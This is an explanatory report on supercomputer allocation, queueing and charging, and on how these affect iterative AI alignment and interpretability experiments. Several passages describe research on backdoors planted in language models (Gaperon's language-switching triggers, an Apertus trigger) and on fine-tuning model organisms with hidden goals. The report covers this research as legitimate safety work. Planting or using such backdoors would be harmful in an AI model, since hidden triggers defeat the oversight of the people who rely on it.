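# Supercomputer allocation and iterative machine learning research

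## How a national supercomputer is shared out

A supercomputer is a large group of computers, called nodes, joined by a fast network so that many of them can work on one problem. Governments pay for most of the large machines that serve open science, and many research groups share each one. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) near Chicago supported more than 2,000 users in 2024. To use a shared machine, a researcher first wins an allocation, which is a right to use a set amount of computing time by a set date. Each piece of work, called a job, then waits in a batch queue until enough nodes are free.

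This system developed around simulations of physical processes. AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as people intend, and interpretability researchers study how trained models produce their outputs. Both groups often work differently, running a small experiment and using the result to design the next one. How well the system suits them depends on how long each of its stages takes and how often they must go through it.

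### Winning an allocation

Centres measure computing time in node-hours or GPU-hours. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that does most of the arithmetic in machine learning, and a GPU-hour is the use of one GPU for one hour. A node usually holds several GPUs. Each node of the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has one 64-core central processor and four GPUs, according to OLCF's *Frontier (HPE Cray EX) Exascale Supercomputer*. The GPU nodes of Perlmutter, at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in California, also have four GPUs each, so one node-hour there equals four GPU-hours.

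Applicants write a proposal, and reviewers judge it against published criteria. In the United States, ACCESS distributes time on machines that the National Science Foundation funds. Its reviewers ask whether the methods suit the question, whether the planned runs can answer it, whether the applicant will use the machine efficiently, and whether the work fits any grant that funds it. Larger requests get more scrutiny. Except at the largest scale, successful applicants receive credits and exchange them for time on a particular machine, whose operator may change or decline the exchange. In Europe, EuroHPC JU is the public body that runs the European Union's shared supercomputers. A committee of scientists and engineers ranks proposals to its regular access calls on scientific and technical excellence.

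The runs in iterative research are hard to plan in advance, because later experiments depend on early results. When a list of experiments makes little sense, ACCESS lets applicants estimate their total use instead, supported by past or early experience.

### One job from submission to finish

Suppose a researcher with an allocation on Perlmutter wants to train a small language model further on new examples, and expects the run to use two nodes for six hours. The researcher first connects to a login node, a shared computer for editing files and submitting jobs. NERSC limits each user there to an eighth of the node's processor capacity, so the training has to run on compute nodes, which only the scheduler can assign.

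The request is short. NERSC's training slides for new users (2024) list its parts as the account to charge, the number and type of nodes, and the walltime limit, which is the longest the job may run before the scheduler stops it. Perlmutter's regular queue accepts limits of up to 48 hours, according to NERSC's *QOSes and Charges*. Our researcher asks for seven hours, to leave a margin. In *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026) describe the arrangement as "run this specified request when resources become available" rather than "run this now".

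The job now waits in a queue, where its place depends on its priority. Under the rules in NERSC's *Job Scheduling*, a waiting job gains one point of priority a minute, but only two jobs per user gain points at any time. If someone submits twenty variants of an experiment at once, eighteen of them wait without gaining priority. A project can move a job up the queue by having double the normal hours deducted from its allocation, or four times the normal hours once such jobs have used a fifth of the allocation. Many centres also apply fairshare, a priority rule that favours projects which have recently used less than their share. France's Jean Zay machine has a version of it. Past use counts less over time. On MARCC, a university cluster in Maryland, its weight halved about every week, so a group that had just used 50,000 hours would have about 25,000 counted against it seven days later.

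A low-priority job can start early through backfill, in which the scheduler places it in a gap that a larger waiting job cannot yet use. SchedMD's *Scheduling Configuration Guide*, the manual for the widely used scheduling program Slurm, says the small job must not delay the expected start of any job with higher priority. NERSC gives the example of a ten-node job at the head of the queue when five nodes are free and five more will be free in an hour. The scheduler can meanwhile start a one-node job of 15 minutes and a four-node job of 59 minutes because both will end before the ten-node job can begin, but it could not start a job with a requested time of 61 minutes.

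Backfill therefore favors short jobs and accurate time limits. If our researcher had asked for the full 48 hours out of caution, few gaps would have been long enough for the job. Backfill also makes start times hard to forecast, because the scheduler rebuilds its whole plan at each pass, and a new job with higher priority can change the order.

Once the job starts, it has its two nodes to itself. The scheduler stops it at the walltime limit, even if the training has not finished. The usual protection is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the job's state from which a later job can resume. Checkpoints also make preemption practical, which means stopping or pausing a running job so that a more urgent one can start. ADMIN Magazine's *Mixed Workload Scheduling* calls preemption pointless if the interrupted job cannot restart from saved state. Modern training software has made saving easier, but frequent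 saves of a large model add to the load on shared storage.

NERSC charges less for jobs that can be interrupted. A preemptible job on Perlmutter's GPU nodes runs for two guaranteed hours at the full rate, then at a quarter of that rate until it finishes or another job displaces it. For ten hours on one node, NERSC would charge 2 + (8 × 0.25) = 4 node-hours instead of 10.

A project that cannot wait in the queue may request a reservation, which sets nodes aside for a fixed period. NERSC charges for the whole reservation at the standard rate, including gaps in which no job runs, so a project that pauses between jobs can use up a lot of its allocation on idle nodes.

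Our researcher's job ends after six hours. NERSC charges 12 node-hours (48 GPU-hours) for using two nodes for six hours, and doesn't charge for the unused seventh hour. The charge would have been the same if the program had used only one GPU in each node, because NERSC charges for all the hardware that a job keeps others from using. For small experiments, it offers a shared queue in which a job takes one or two GPUs and is charged for that fraction of a node. The researcher then reads the result, changes the experiment and submits a new job. This cycle is called an experiment loop, and each new job enters the queue without the priority that the last one built up.

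### Why centres review and queue

In *Interactive and Urgent HPC*, Reuther, Brown and colleagues (2024) trace these habits to the cost of the machines. They write that for about fifty years, centres have treated supercomputers like telescopes, as expensive instruments that call for proposals, planning and careful scheduling. A centre justifies the purchase by keeping the machine busy, and use above 95% is common. A queue serves that aim well because another job is always ready when a node comes free.

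Review is also a way to justify who gets a scarce public resource. In the *Department of Energy High-End Computing Revitalization Act of 2004*, the US Congress required the department to give researchers access to its most advanced machines "on a competitive, merit-reviewed basis". ACCESS describes its own review as a form of curation for when demand exceeds supply.

Simulations suited both the proposal process and the queue. A team had to settle the parameters, starting conditions and mesh (the grid of points on which a simulation computes) well before a run, so it could describe the run in a proposal. A few days in a queue added little to months of preparation. Some centres still favour large, well-planned jobs in how they charge for computing time. NERSC, for example, halves the charge for regular GPU jobs that use 128 nodes or more.

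Reuther and colleagues argue that a significant subset of jobs, including exploratory machine learning, are more useful to their owners when they start without waiting in a queue. Centres have several ways to start such jobs immediately, but most require keeping some nodes idle, which lowers utilisation, the measure by which many centres judge themselves.

### Why a full machine means a long wait

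Queueing theory shows how much that figure costs in waiting. The simplest case is a single server that handles one job at a time. An approximation that goes back to the mathematician John Kingman in the early 1960s gives the average wait:

wait ≈ (u / (1 − u)) × ((ca² + cs²) / 2) × mean job length

Here u is utilisation, the share of time the server is busy. The term ca measures how irregularly jobs arrive, and is the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals divided by the average gap. The term cs is the same ratio for job lengths. Both are 0 if jobs of equal length arrive at equal intervals, and 1 in the standard textbook case, where arrivals are random and many short jobs mix with a few long ones.

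In that case, with jobs that last four hours on average, the first factor at 70% utilisation is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and the average wait is about 9 hours. The wait rises to 36 hours at 90% and 76 hours at 95%. Going from 90% to 95% adds more waiting than going from 70% to 90%, because a server that is busy 95% of the time has only 5% of its time to work off a backlog. Irregular jobs increase the wait further. If cs were 2 instead of 1, the wait at 90% would rise from 36 hours to 90.

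A cluster with many nodes does better. Li and Goldberg (2017), in *Simple and explicit bounds for multi-server queues with 1/(1-ρ) scaling*, review results which show that, near full use, a group of n servers behaves much like one server working n times as fast. In the textbook case the average wait is

wait = P × mean job length / (n × (1 − u))

where P is the probability that a new job finds every server busy. Since P cannot exceed 1, this gives a ceiling for each level of use:

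| Utilisation | Average wait, one server | Average wait, ten servers |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 9 hours | at most 1.3 hours |
| 90% | 36 hours | at most 4 hours |
| 95% | 76 hours | at most 8 hours |

The waits are far shorter, but the climb remains. Going from 90% to 95% still doubles the ceiling, and P rises as well.

The many-server formula assumes that every job needs one server, but supercomputer jobs can need many. Grosof and Ayhan (2025), in *Multiserver-job Response Time under Multilevel Scaling*, studied a system in which each job needs either one server or all of them, and jobs start strictly in order of arrival. A whole-machine job at the head of the line must wait for every server to empty, and every job behind it waits too. They found that, at equal utilisation, queues are much longer when the work divides fairly evenly between small and large jobs than when one kind dominates.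 They name Frontier as a machine with jobs at both extremes. ALCF's Polaris had a mixed load in 2024, when jobs that took a fifth of the machine or more accounted for 55% of the hours, according to ALCF's *2024 Operational Assessment Report*. Grosof and Ayhan's model leaves out backfill, which runs smaller jobs on servers that would otherwise sit idle while a large job waits, so their result probably overstates the problem on a real machine.

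None of these formulas predicts the wait of a particular job. Priority rules shift waiting from some users to others, and a short job on one node may start within minutes by filling a gap in the schedule. Reuther and colleagues put real waits at anywhere from minutes to weeks. But as in the theory, shortening the queue means leaving more nodes idle. Polaris ran at 94.7% utilisation in 2024. Running it at 70% would leave roughly 140 more of its 560 nodes idle at any moment, which few centres could defend to their funding agencies.

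### Three delays

This system can delay a researcher at three points, and a reform that shortens one delay may leave the others unchanged.

Time to award is the period between applying and being able to use the machine. Proposals in the main round for NERSC's 2025 allocation year were due on 7 October 2024 (Norman, 2024). NERSC's allocation years begin in the second half of January, so applicants in the main round wait more than three months. NERSC continued to accept new projects for its 2025 year until 1 November.

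A team that planned its simulations in advance can submit them together so that their waits overlap, but a researcher who needs each result before designing the next run has to queue again every time. With the single-server figures above, twenty successive runs would spend a total of about eight days in the queue at 70% use, 30 days at 90% and 63 days at 95%. Even a short wait matters when the run itself is short, and NERSC warns users that a job may queue for much longer than it is allowed to run.

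The last delay comes when unused hours expire and a researcher has to apply again. ACCESS projects forfeit any hours left at the end of an allocation period, and after the largest awards a big remainder can count against the next request. NERSC also takes hours back during the year from projects that fall behind, because hours that pile up unused early in the year cannot all fit on the machine before the year ends. Slow starts are normal. NERSC reported that by July 2023, with 54% of the allocation year gone, the median project had used 21% of its award. In April 2024, according to NERSC's *Allocation Reductions*, only 27% of projects were on pace to use at least 90% of theirs.

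Exploratory work is especially prone to this. ALCF reports that projects with discretionary time, which is awarded outside the main competitions, leave much of it unused because they are exploratory. NERSC exempts its exploratory projects from the reductions during the year. The German climate computing centre (DKRZ) does not refund expired hours, because other projects have usually run on them already, and it advises users to keep at least one job in the queue at all times (*Can I get my compute time back?*). Researchers may be unable to do so while they are still studying their last result.

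## What alignment and interpretability experiments ask of a machine

Four kinds of experiment are common in alignment and interpretability work: editing a model's internal activations, training sparse autoencoders, fine-tuning a model to show a behaviour, and pretraining small models repeatedly. They take from seconds on one GPU to weeks on several, and they differ in how often researchers must study one result before designing the next run.

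Several recent experiments use Gaperon, a family of English-French language models from Inria, France's national research institute for computer science. During training, its developers planted harmless backdoors, which are hidden responses to triggers. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch to German. Because researchers know the triggers and software can recognise the output language, they can easily measure whether an experiment has switched a backdoor on or off.

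### Editing activations

A language model is a stack of layers, which pass numbers known as activations from one to the next. Researchers change these numbers in the middle of a computation to find out which parts of the model produce a behaviour. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the Gaperon model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Their method, activation patching, runs each prompt through the model three times. In the clean pass the prompt includes the trigger, and the researchers save the activations. In the corrupt pass, noise replaces the trigger and the output returns to English. The patched pass repeats the corrupt one but restores the saved activation at a single component. The share of the effect that comes back measures what the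 component contributes:

recovery = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt) × 100%

Each term is the model's average score for a set of French word-pieces minus its average score for a set of English ones.

The tests build on one another. Patching whole layers showed that the trigger's signal forms in layers 3 to 7. The team also tested all 128 attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text) in layers 3 to 6, and none accounted for more than about 3% of the effect. A single component in the last layer accounted for about 63%.

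Testing the heads takes 128 × 100 prompts × 5 samples of noise, or 64,000 patched passes, but each pass needs little computation. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one), so with prompts of 100 tokens the whole test comes to about 10¹⁷ operations. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) lists a peak of 310 trillion operations a second for the A100, a common data-centre GPU. At a third of that speed, one A100 would finish in about 17 minutes. Editing one component on a few prompts takes seconds, so almost any queue wait is longer than the experiment. *eDIF* (2025) describes European machines such as LUMI and MareNostrum 5 as not optimised for this interactive work, and proposes remote access to models' internals instead.

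### Training sparse autoencoders

Activations are hard to interpret number by number. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites them as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For a list of activations x, it computes a strength hⱼ for each feature j, most of them zero, and rebuilds the original as

x ≈ b + Σ hⱼdⱼ

where dⱼ is the direction that stands for feature j and b is a constant. Training favours accurate reconstruction with few active features. Ideally each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as French text.

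Researchers don't know in advance which layer, dictionary size or degree of sparsity will work best, so they run a sweep, a set of runs with settings listed beforehand. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Gaperon with 4 billion tokens per run. One sweep on the 8-billion-parameter model covers two layers, three sites within each layer, two dictionary sizes and two sparsity settings, for a total of 24 runs. Repeating it with a second type of autoencoder and a second set of training text brings the total to 96. No run depends on another's result, so a team could submit all 96 on the same day.

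Each run takes much more computation than an activation edit. Feeding 4 billion tokens through the first half of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, and training the autoencoder adds another 20 to 80 percent, depending on the size of its dictionary. At the speed assumed above, the whole run takes roughly 100 to 155 hours on one A100, or 13 to 19 hours on eight. Antoun and colleagues used B200s, which are several times faster.

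A team can save the activations to avoid recomputing them, but those from one site in one layer take up about 33 terabytes. Good software can collect activations quickly. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes gathering 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model.

### Fine-tuning a model to show a behaviour

To study a rare behaviour such as deception, researchers often need a model that reliably shows it. They make one by fine-tuning (training an existing model further on chosen examples) and call the result a model organism. Neel Nanda's *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025) gives the example of a model that researchers built with a hidden goal so that others could test whether their auditing methods would find it.

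The runs are usually short. Ten thousand examples of 500 tokens make 5 million tokens, and training takes about six operations per parameter per token. One pass through the data with an 8-billion-parameter model would therefore take about 40 minutes at the speed of one A100. Larger models and repeated passes raise that to hours. Ethan Perez, an alignment researcher, advises in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024) that runs a team repeats often should take no longer than about 16 hours. Memory is a tighter limit than time. Updating every parameter of the 8-billion-parameter model takes around 130 gigabytes, more than one A100 holds, but methods that train only a small set of added parameters fit on one GPU.

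Perez names the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes through the training data as the settings that matter most, and a sweep can cover all three. But if the model misbehaves only on prompts that resemble its training data, the researcher has to rewrite the training examples, and needs to see the failure to know what to change.

### Repeated small pretraining runs

Some questions concern what a model learns when it is trained from scratch. Antoun and colleagues tested Apertus, an open model family whose training text contained 50 conversations, repeated twice, meant to plant a trigger for German responses. The trigger did not work reliably, and they suggest there were too few examples. Testing that explanation directly would mean training several new models with different numbers of examples.

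Researchers can retrain small models, but the runs are long. Khandelwal and colleagues timed individual training steps to estimate how long it would take to retrain Pythia, a family of open language models. On four A100s, the 160-million-parameter model would take three days (288 GPU-hours) and the 1-billion-parameter model would take 18 days (1,728 GPU-hours). On eight newer H100s, they would take one day and four days. Under Perlmutter's 48-hour limit, an 18-day run needs at least nine jobs in succession, with each new job resuming from the last checkpoint.

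| Experiment | One run on A100s | Choices a team can list in advance | Choices that usually wait for a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing activations, 8 billion parameters | Seconds to about 20 minutes on 1 GPU | Which components to test within a layer | Which layer or mechanism to examine next |
| Sparse autoencoder, 8 billion parameters | About 13 to 19 hours on 8 GPUs | Layer, dictionary size, sparsity | How to repair training that fails |
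| Fine-tuning, 8 billion parameters | Under an hour to about 16 hours on 1 to 8 GPUs | Learning rate, batch size, number of passes | How to rewrite the examples |
| Small pretraining, 160 million to 1 billion parameters | 3 to 18 days on 4 GPUs | Number of planted examples, random seeds | What to change if no version shows the effect |

The times for the first three rows are estimates from operation counts, and inefficient software can make them several times longer.

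### The case for short loops

In *My Research Process* (2025), Nanda advises researchers to make their feedback loop, the time from having an idea to seeing its result, as short as they can. Nanda argues that researchers usually start a project confused and need many rounds of evidence that "can't be parallelised". In the guide for newcomers, Nanda suggests aiming for a new plot every few minutes where experiments allow it, and changing approach after two hours without learning anything. Researchers can't follow that advice if each run waits half a day in a queue.

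Perez gives similar advice for alignment work outside interpretability, borrowing the principle of reducing uncertainty as fast as possible from the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. This means running the quickest informative test first. Perez recommends sending a model 10 to 100 messages by hand before fine-tuning anything, and leaving reinforcement learning, which needs longer runs and more complicated code, until last. MAIA, a student group at MIT, lists "designing fast experimental loops" among the skills its alignment course teaches.

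A queue gives researchers less reason to start with a short test, because it adds the same delay to a short test as to a long one. Suppose a two-hour test and a two-day training run are equally likely to show that an idea is wrong. With no queue, the short test finishes 24 times as fast. If both wait 12 hours to start, they take 14 and 60 hours, so the short test is only about four times as fast.

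For experiments that take hours, Perez recommends running one overnight, reading the result in the morning and preparing the next during the day. A team that works this way loses no time to a queue if the wait and the run together fit into the night.

### One award at two speeds

In a hypothetical three-month award, a researcher has 63 ten-hour working days. Each run takes two hours on eight GPUs, or 16 GPU-hours, and the researcher needs half an hour to study the result and prepare the next run.

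| Wait in the queue | Length of one loop | Loops per day | Loops in the award | GPU-hours used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2.75 hours | 3 | 189 | 3,024 |
| 12 hours | 14.5 hours | 1 | 63 | 1,008 |

With the short wait, three loops take 8.25 hours, and a fourth would run past the end of the day. With the long wait, the researcher submits a run in the evening and reads the result the next morning. At that pace, two-thirds of a 3,024 GPU-hour award would expire unused. The comparison favors the slower machine, because a researcher with the short wait could also leave a fourth run overnight and complete 252 loops.

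Small reductions in the wait may achieve nothing. If it fell from 12 hours to eight, a run submitted at 8:30 a.m. would finish at 6:30 p.m., half an hour after the working day ends. The wait would have to fall to seven hours for the researcher to read one result and submit another run before leaving.

The obvious remedy is to run several variants at once. A researcher with the 12-hour wait could submit three variants every evening, complete 189 runs and use all 3,024 GPU-hours. If the three are sparse autoencoders for different layers, this recovers everything lost to the wait.

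Batches work less well when each result decides the next run. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many examples it takes to plant a backdoor by fine-tuning, and each run shows whether a given number is enough. Three runs in succession, each testing the middle of the remaining range, narrow the range to an eighth of its width, while three simultaneous runs narrow it only to a quarter. Narrowing it to an eighth in one night takes seven simultaneous runs, which use 112 GPU-hours instead of 48. Over the whole award, seven runs a night would use 7,056 GPU-hours, more than twice the budget.

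The number of runs grows quickly with each step prepared in advance. If each result could lead to any of three next experiments, preparing for three steps takes 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 runs. The researcher must also list all the possible next experiments beforehand, and an unexpected result often leads to one that was not on the list.

A single error may also stop every variant in a batch. If it stops the program in the first minute, the researcher with the short wait loses perhaps half an hour, while the other loses a day. The scheduler can add a further delay. On Perlmutter, only two of a user's waiting jobs gain priority at a time, so it would make sense to pack seven runs into one 14-node job, but a job of that size fits into fewer of the gaps that backfill uses.

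### Does waiting improve the planning?

Defenders of proposals and queues could argue that slow access makes researchers plan better. Teams must explain what their runs will show when they apply, and a day between runs gives them time to think. Nanda concedes that haste can produce sloppy work and bugs that take more time later, and estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because their authors were not sceptical enough. When runs need little compute, it is also easy to try many settings and report the best. Antoun and colleagues report the best result in each group of runs, and acknowledge that their confidence intervals do not correct for this selection.

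Research on scarce computing gives the reply some indirect support. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) says academics have often turned tight limits into creative ideas that others later scaled up. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on papers from leading language-processing conferences. But *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that projects with more GPU power were more likely to reach top venues. Well-equipped groups tend to have other advantages too, so neither of the last two studies can isolate the effect of the machines. Both also concern the amount of computing available to researchers, and a group with a large allocation can still wait days for each job.

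The reply is weak on waiting itself. A researcher with immediate access can still spend a day planning, but isn't forced to wait as one in a queue is. Good plans also depend on early results, which a queue delays. The reply is more convincing late in a project, when the hypothesis is settled. Nanda also accepts long, conclusive experiments at that stage.

### Three months on Dalia

An interpretability project in France is one example of a fixed award. In November 2025, GENCI, the public body that provides France's national supercomputers, announced Dalia, a single rack of 72 GPUs (GENCI, 2025). One of Dalia's first three flagship projects came from ALMAnaCH, an Inria team in Paris that works on language models. The team planned to train sparse autoencoders on Gaperon models of 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters over about three months, ending in early 2026. The whole machine supplies about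 155,000 GPU-hours in 90 days, which ALMAnaCH had to share with other projects.

The team published its results in September 2026 in *LLM Forensics* and released Gaperon-Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for the two smaller models. In the paper, the team thanks GENCI for time on Dalia and the older Jean Zay machine.

Its main finding is that a feature that detects a backdoor often cannot control it. Many features were active on prompts with the trigger but almost never on ordinary text or translation requests, so they could be used to detect the backdoor. But in most parts of the model, removing such features left the backdoor working. The exceptions were in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. In the best French run there, removing the selected features cut the share of triggered outputs in French from 82% to 3%, and amplifying one feature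 made the model continue 89% of ordinary English prompts in French. For German, removal at the same layer cut the share from 92% to zero, but amplifying a feature had no effect. The team suspects that the models saw too little German in training for a single feature to make them produce it.

The 24-billion-parameter model was less successful. Antoun and colleagues tried several layers and many settings, but training did not reliably converge on a usable solution, and the cost of computing limited further attempts. A fixed award suits a sweep over known settings, but when training fails for an unknown reason, researchers have to diagnose it repeatedly and can't easily predict how many attempts they will need. Faster access might not have been enough here, because the paper cites the cost of computing as the limit and mentions neither a queue nor the end of the award.

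Even the successful sweeps relied on earlier work done in sequence. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues had found that the triggers reuse the model's ordinary language components at all three model sizes (*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, 2026). Kulumba and colleagues then found that the signal passes through the last token of the prompt, which is where the autoencoder study took its measurements.

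### How many GPUs academics can use

Most academics work with far less than Dalia. In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. More than half (57%) used GPUs to analyse models, but only 17% pretrained models with fewer than 1 billion parameters. One respondent reported waiting up to two or three days for GPUs. With a two-day wait, the three-month award above would allow at most 43 loops, even if the researcher worked nights and weekends. The survey was small and recruited people by word of mouth and social media, so its percentages are rough.

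A larger survey of language-processing researchers, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), covered industry as well as universities. Of the 229 people who answered its question about GPUs, 62% had access to fewer than eight. Fifteen people had access to about 86% of the GPUs that respondents reported.

Both surveys are now old, and newer figures come mostly from published papers and institutions. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* shows a gradual rise in the number of GPUs used. Among papers that gave a number, the share using one or two fell from 49.5% in 2020 to 35.9% in 2025, when only 11.7% used nine or more. The median paper's hardware had a peak speed of 1,248 trillion operations a second, about the same as four A100s. These figures leave out projects that researchers never attempted for lack of GPUs. Part of the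 rise may also reflect a change in which papers report their hardware, since about 49% gave both the model and number of GPUs in 2025, up from about 15% in 2020.

*Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users at Australian institutions in 2024. If GPUs were divided equally at that ratio, one eight-GPU run would use the shares of about 23 users. In France, a 2025 user survey in GENCI's *2025, année charnière pour l’Intelligence artificielle au service de la science* found that about 70% of respondents expected to need more GPU time.

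No recent survey has replaced the one from 2024, and *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, published in November 2026, still relies on it for the computing available to an individual academic. The paper finds that access to US national machines is also concentrated. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the universities with the highest research activity made up about 71% of users and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

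## INCITE and Frontier: awards for very large jobs

The US Department of Energy runs two exascale machines for open science, Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne. Each can perform more than a billion billion calculations a second. Up to 60% of the time on both goes to INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment), a yearly competition open to researchers in any country. Winners pay nothing if they publish their results.

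INCITE accepted proposals for 2027 from 8 April to 15 June 2026 and planned to announce awards in November. The awards begin on 1 February 2027, according to Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar (2026), in *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar*. Successful applicants therefore wait at least seven and a half months after submitting a proposal to start. If the next round keeps the same calendar, a team that thought of its project in July 2026 will wait about 19 months.

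Awards last one to three years, with a renewal review each year, and typically provide 500,000 to 2 million node-hours a year. At four GPUs per node, even 500,000 node-hours is 2 million GPU-hours, about 660 times the 3,024 GPU-hours in the hypothetical three-month award above.

Applicants write up to 15 pages on the science, the methods and the performance of their software. International panels judge scientific merit, with a separate data and AI panel for some proposals, and staff at the two centres judge whether the software is ready for the machine. For 2026, Berrill and colleagues report 142 proposals and 75 awards. Reviewers found 88% of the proposals worthy of computing time, but only 46% of new proposals received any. Applicants for Frontier asked for more than twice the hours available.

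Teams can include exploratory runs in the application, listing how many they expect, on how many nodes and for how long, alongside their main runs. This lets them budget for uncertainty, but they have to guess a year ahead how many attempts they will need. They must also tie the hours to dated milestones, and reviewers have marked down proposals without a well-developed plan.

### What counts as a capability job

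INCITE looks for capability jobs, which need a large share of the machine at once. It usually expects production runs to use at least 20% of a system, which on Frontier means nearly 2,000 of its 9,856 nodes.

Many smaller runs, including parameter sweeps, can qualify together if a smaller machine could not finish them in a reasonable time and the team has software to manage them. Bundling small jobs merely to reach the 20% mark does not qualify. The 96-run sparse autoencoder sweep described earlier would take at most about 15,000 A100 GPU-hours, less than 1% of the GPU-hours in a small INCITE award. Reviewers would probably send it to a smaller machine.

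INCITE welcomes AI proposals and judges them by the same criteria as other proposals. Its examples of suitable work include deep learning, hyperparameter optimisation and interactive workflows. An interpretability project could therefore qualify by subject, but few would be large enough. INCITE's only special track reserves 10% of the time for researchers within ten years of their doctorate who have not led an INCITE project before.

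### Two other routes

The Department distributes most of the remaining time through the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), which favours high-risk work related to the Department's mission. ALCC also covers Perlmutter. The ALCC year runs from July to June, and the call for the year starting in July 2026 was open by November 2025, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025). In July 2025 the Department of Energy (2025) awarded more than 38 million node-hours to 56 projects, an average of about 680,000 each.

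The directors of the two centres allocate the remaining 10% at their discretion, and researchers can apply for it at any time of year.

| Route | Share of Frontier and Aurora | When to apply | Typical award | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Up to 60% | Once a year, April to June | 500,000 to 2 million node-hours | Peer reviewers and centre managers |
| ALCC | 10% to 30% | Once a year | Hundreds of thousands of node-hours | Department of Energy |
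| Director's discretionary | 10% | At any time | Up to thousands of node-hours | Centre directors |

Discretionary time is the most realistic route for a small alignment team. An award of 3,000 node-hours would cover 75 ten-hour runs on four nodes each. But the centres offer this time largely so that teams can adapt their software and collect the performance figures that an INCITE proposal needs, and discretionary jobs still wait in the same queue.

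### Frontier's queue

On Frontier, a job's priority depends mainly on how long it has waited. Oak Ridge gives the largest jobs a head start, so that the scheduler treats them as if they had joined the queue days earlier. Larger jobs may also run for longer, as the limits in OLCF's *Frontier User Guide* show:

| Nodes requested | Longest run | Head start |
|---|---|---|
| 5,645 to 9,472 | 12 hours | 8 days |
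| 1,882 to 5,644 | 12 hours | 4 days |
| 184 to 1,881 | 12 hours | None |
| 92 to 183 | 6 hours | None |
| 1 to 91 | 2 hours | None |

A four-node job that has waited three days still ranks behind a 2,000-node job submitted a minute ago, though backfill may start it first.

Each user can have up to 100 jobs in the queue, but only four can be eligible to start at any time. An extended queue accepts longer runs on few nodes, up to 64 nodes and 24 hours. Each user can run only one job there at a time, with one more eligible to follow.

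Oak Ridge also offers debug access for short tests, which get higher priority than ordinary jobs of the same size. A user can have one debug job at a time, for at most two hours, and may not chain debug jobs together or use them for production runs. Debug jobs are good for checking that a program starts and saves its state correctly.

Many of the experiments described earlier fit within two hours, including most activation edits and a short fine-tuning run on an 8-billion-parameter model. But Oak Ridge charges for whole nodes, so a researcher who needs one GPU would do better to run several variants at once. Slurm counts eight GPUs on each Frontier node because each of the node's four GPU modules contains two chips.

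### A ten-hour run on four nodes

Suppose a team wants to fine-tune a larger model, and the training takes ten hours on four nodes. Loading the model takes ten minutes at the start of each job, and saving a checkpoint takes five minutes at the end.

In the ordinary queue, each two-hour job leaves 105 minutes for training, so ten hours of training takes five full jobs and a sixth that lasts 90 minutes. Together they run for 11.5 hours and use 46 node-hours. Each checkpoint must hold the model, the optimiser state and the position in the data. Slurm can send a program a signal a set number of seconds before the time limit, but the team has to write the code that saves a checkpoint in response.

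The team can submit all six jobs at once and tell the scheduler to start each one only after the previous job succeeds. Nobody has to resubmit at night, though each job may still wait in the queue. If every wait is four hours, the last job finishes 35.5 hours after the first submission. A single job in the extended queue with the same four-hour wait would finish 14.25 hours after submission, and it would still be faster unless it waited more than about 25 hours.

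| Method | Jobs | Node-hours | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queue, 4 nodes | 6 | 46 | Up to six waits |
| Extended queue, 4 nodes | 1 | 41 | One running job per user |
| Ordinary queue, 23 nodes | 1 | 46 | Training must speed up in proportion to the nodes |
| Ordinary queue, 184 nodes shared by 46 runs | 1 | 41 per run | All 46 runs must be ready together |

Spreading the run over 23 nodes would bring it just under two hours, but small training jobs rarely speed up in proportion to the number of nodes. The last method uses the longer time limit for large jobs. A team with 46 variants can pack them into one 184-node job and run each for the full ten hours without interruption. The extended queue also accepts up to 16 four-node runs packed into one job. Neither option helps when each run depends on the previous one.

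A team can ask for a longer time limit or higher priority, and an Oak Ridge committee reviews these requests weekly. The team can also request a reservation, but OLCF cancels it if fewer than half of the reserved nodes are active for more than 30 minutes. A researcher who leaves the nodes idle that long while studying a result could therefore lose the reservation.

### Hours used late

Oak Ridge can take back hours from INCITE projects that start slowly. Under OLCF's published policy, a project that has used less than 10% of its award by 1 May can lose up to 30% of the balance. A project that had used 40,000 of its 500,000 node-hours could therefore lose up to 138,000. On 1 September, the maximum loss is 75% of the balance for projects that have used less than 10% of their award, half for those under 33%, and a third for those under 50%. If Oak Ridge keeps these dates for 2027, when awards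 start in February, teams will have three months to use enough hours to avoid the first cut.

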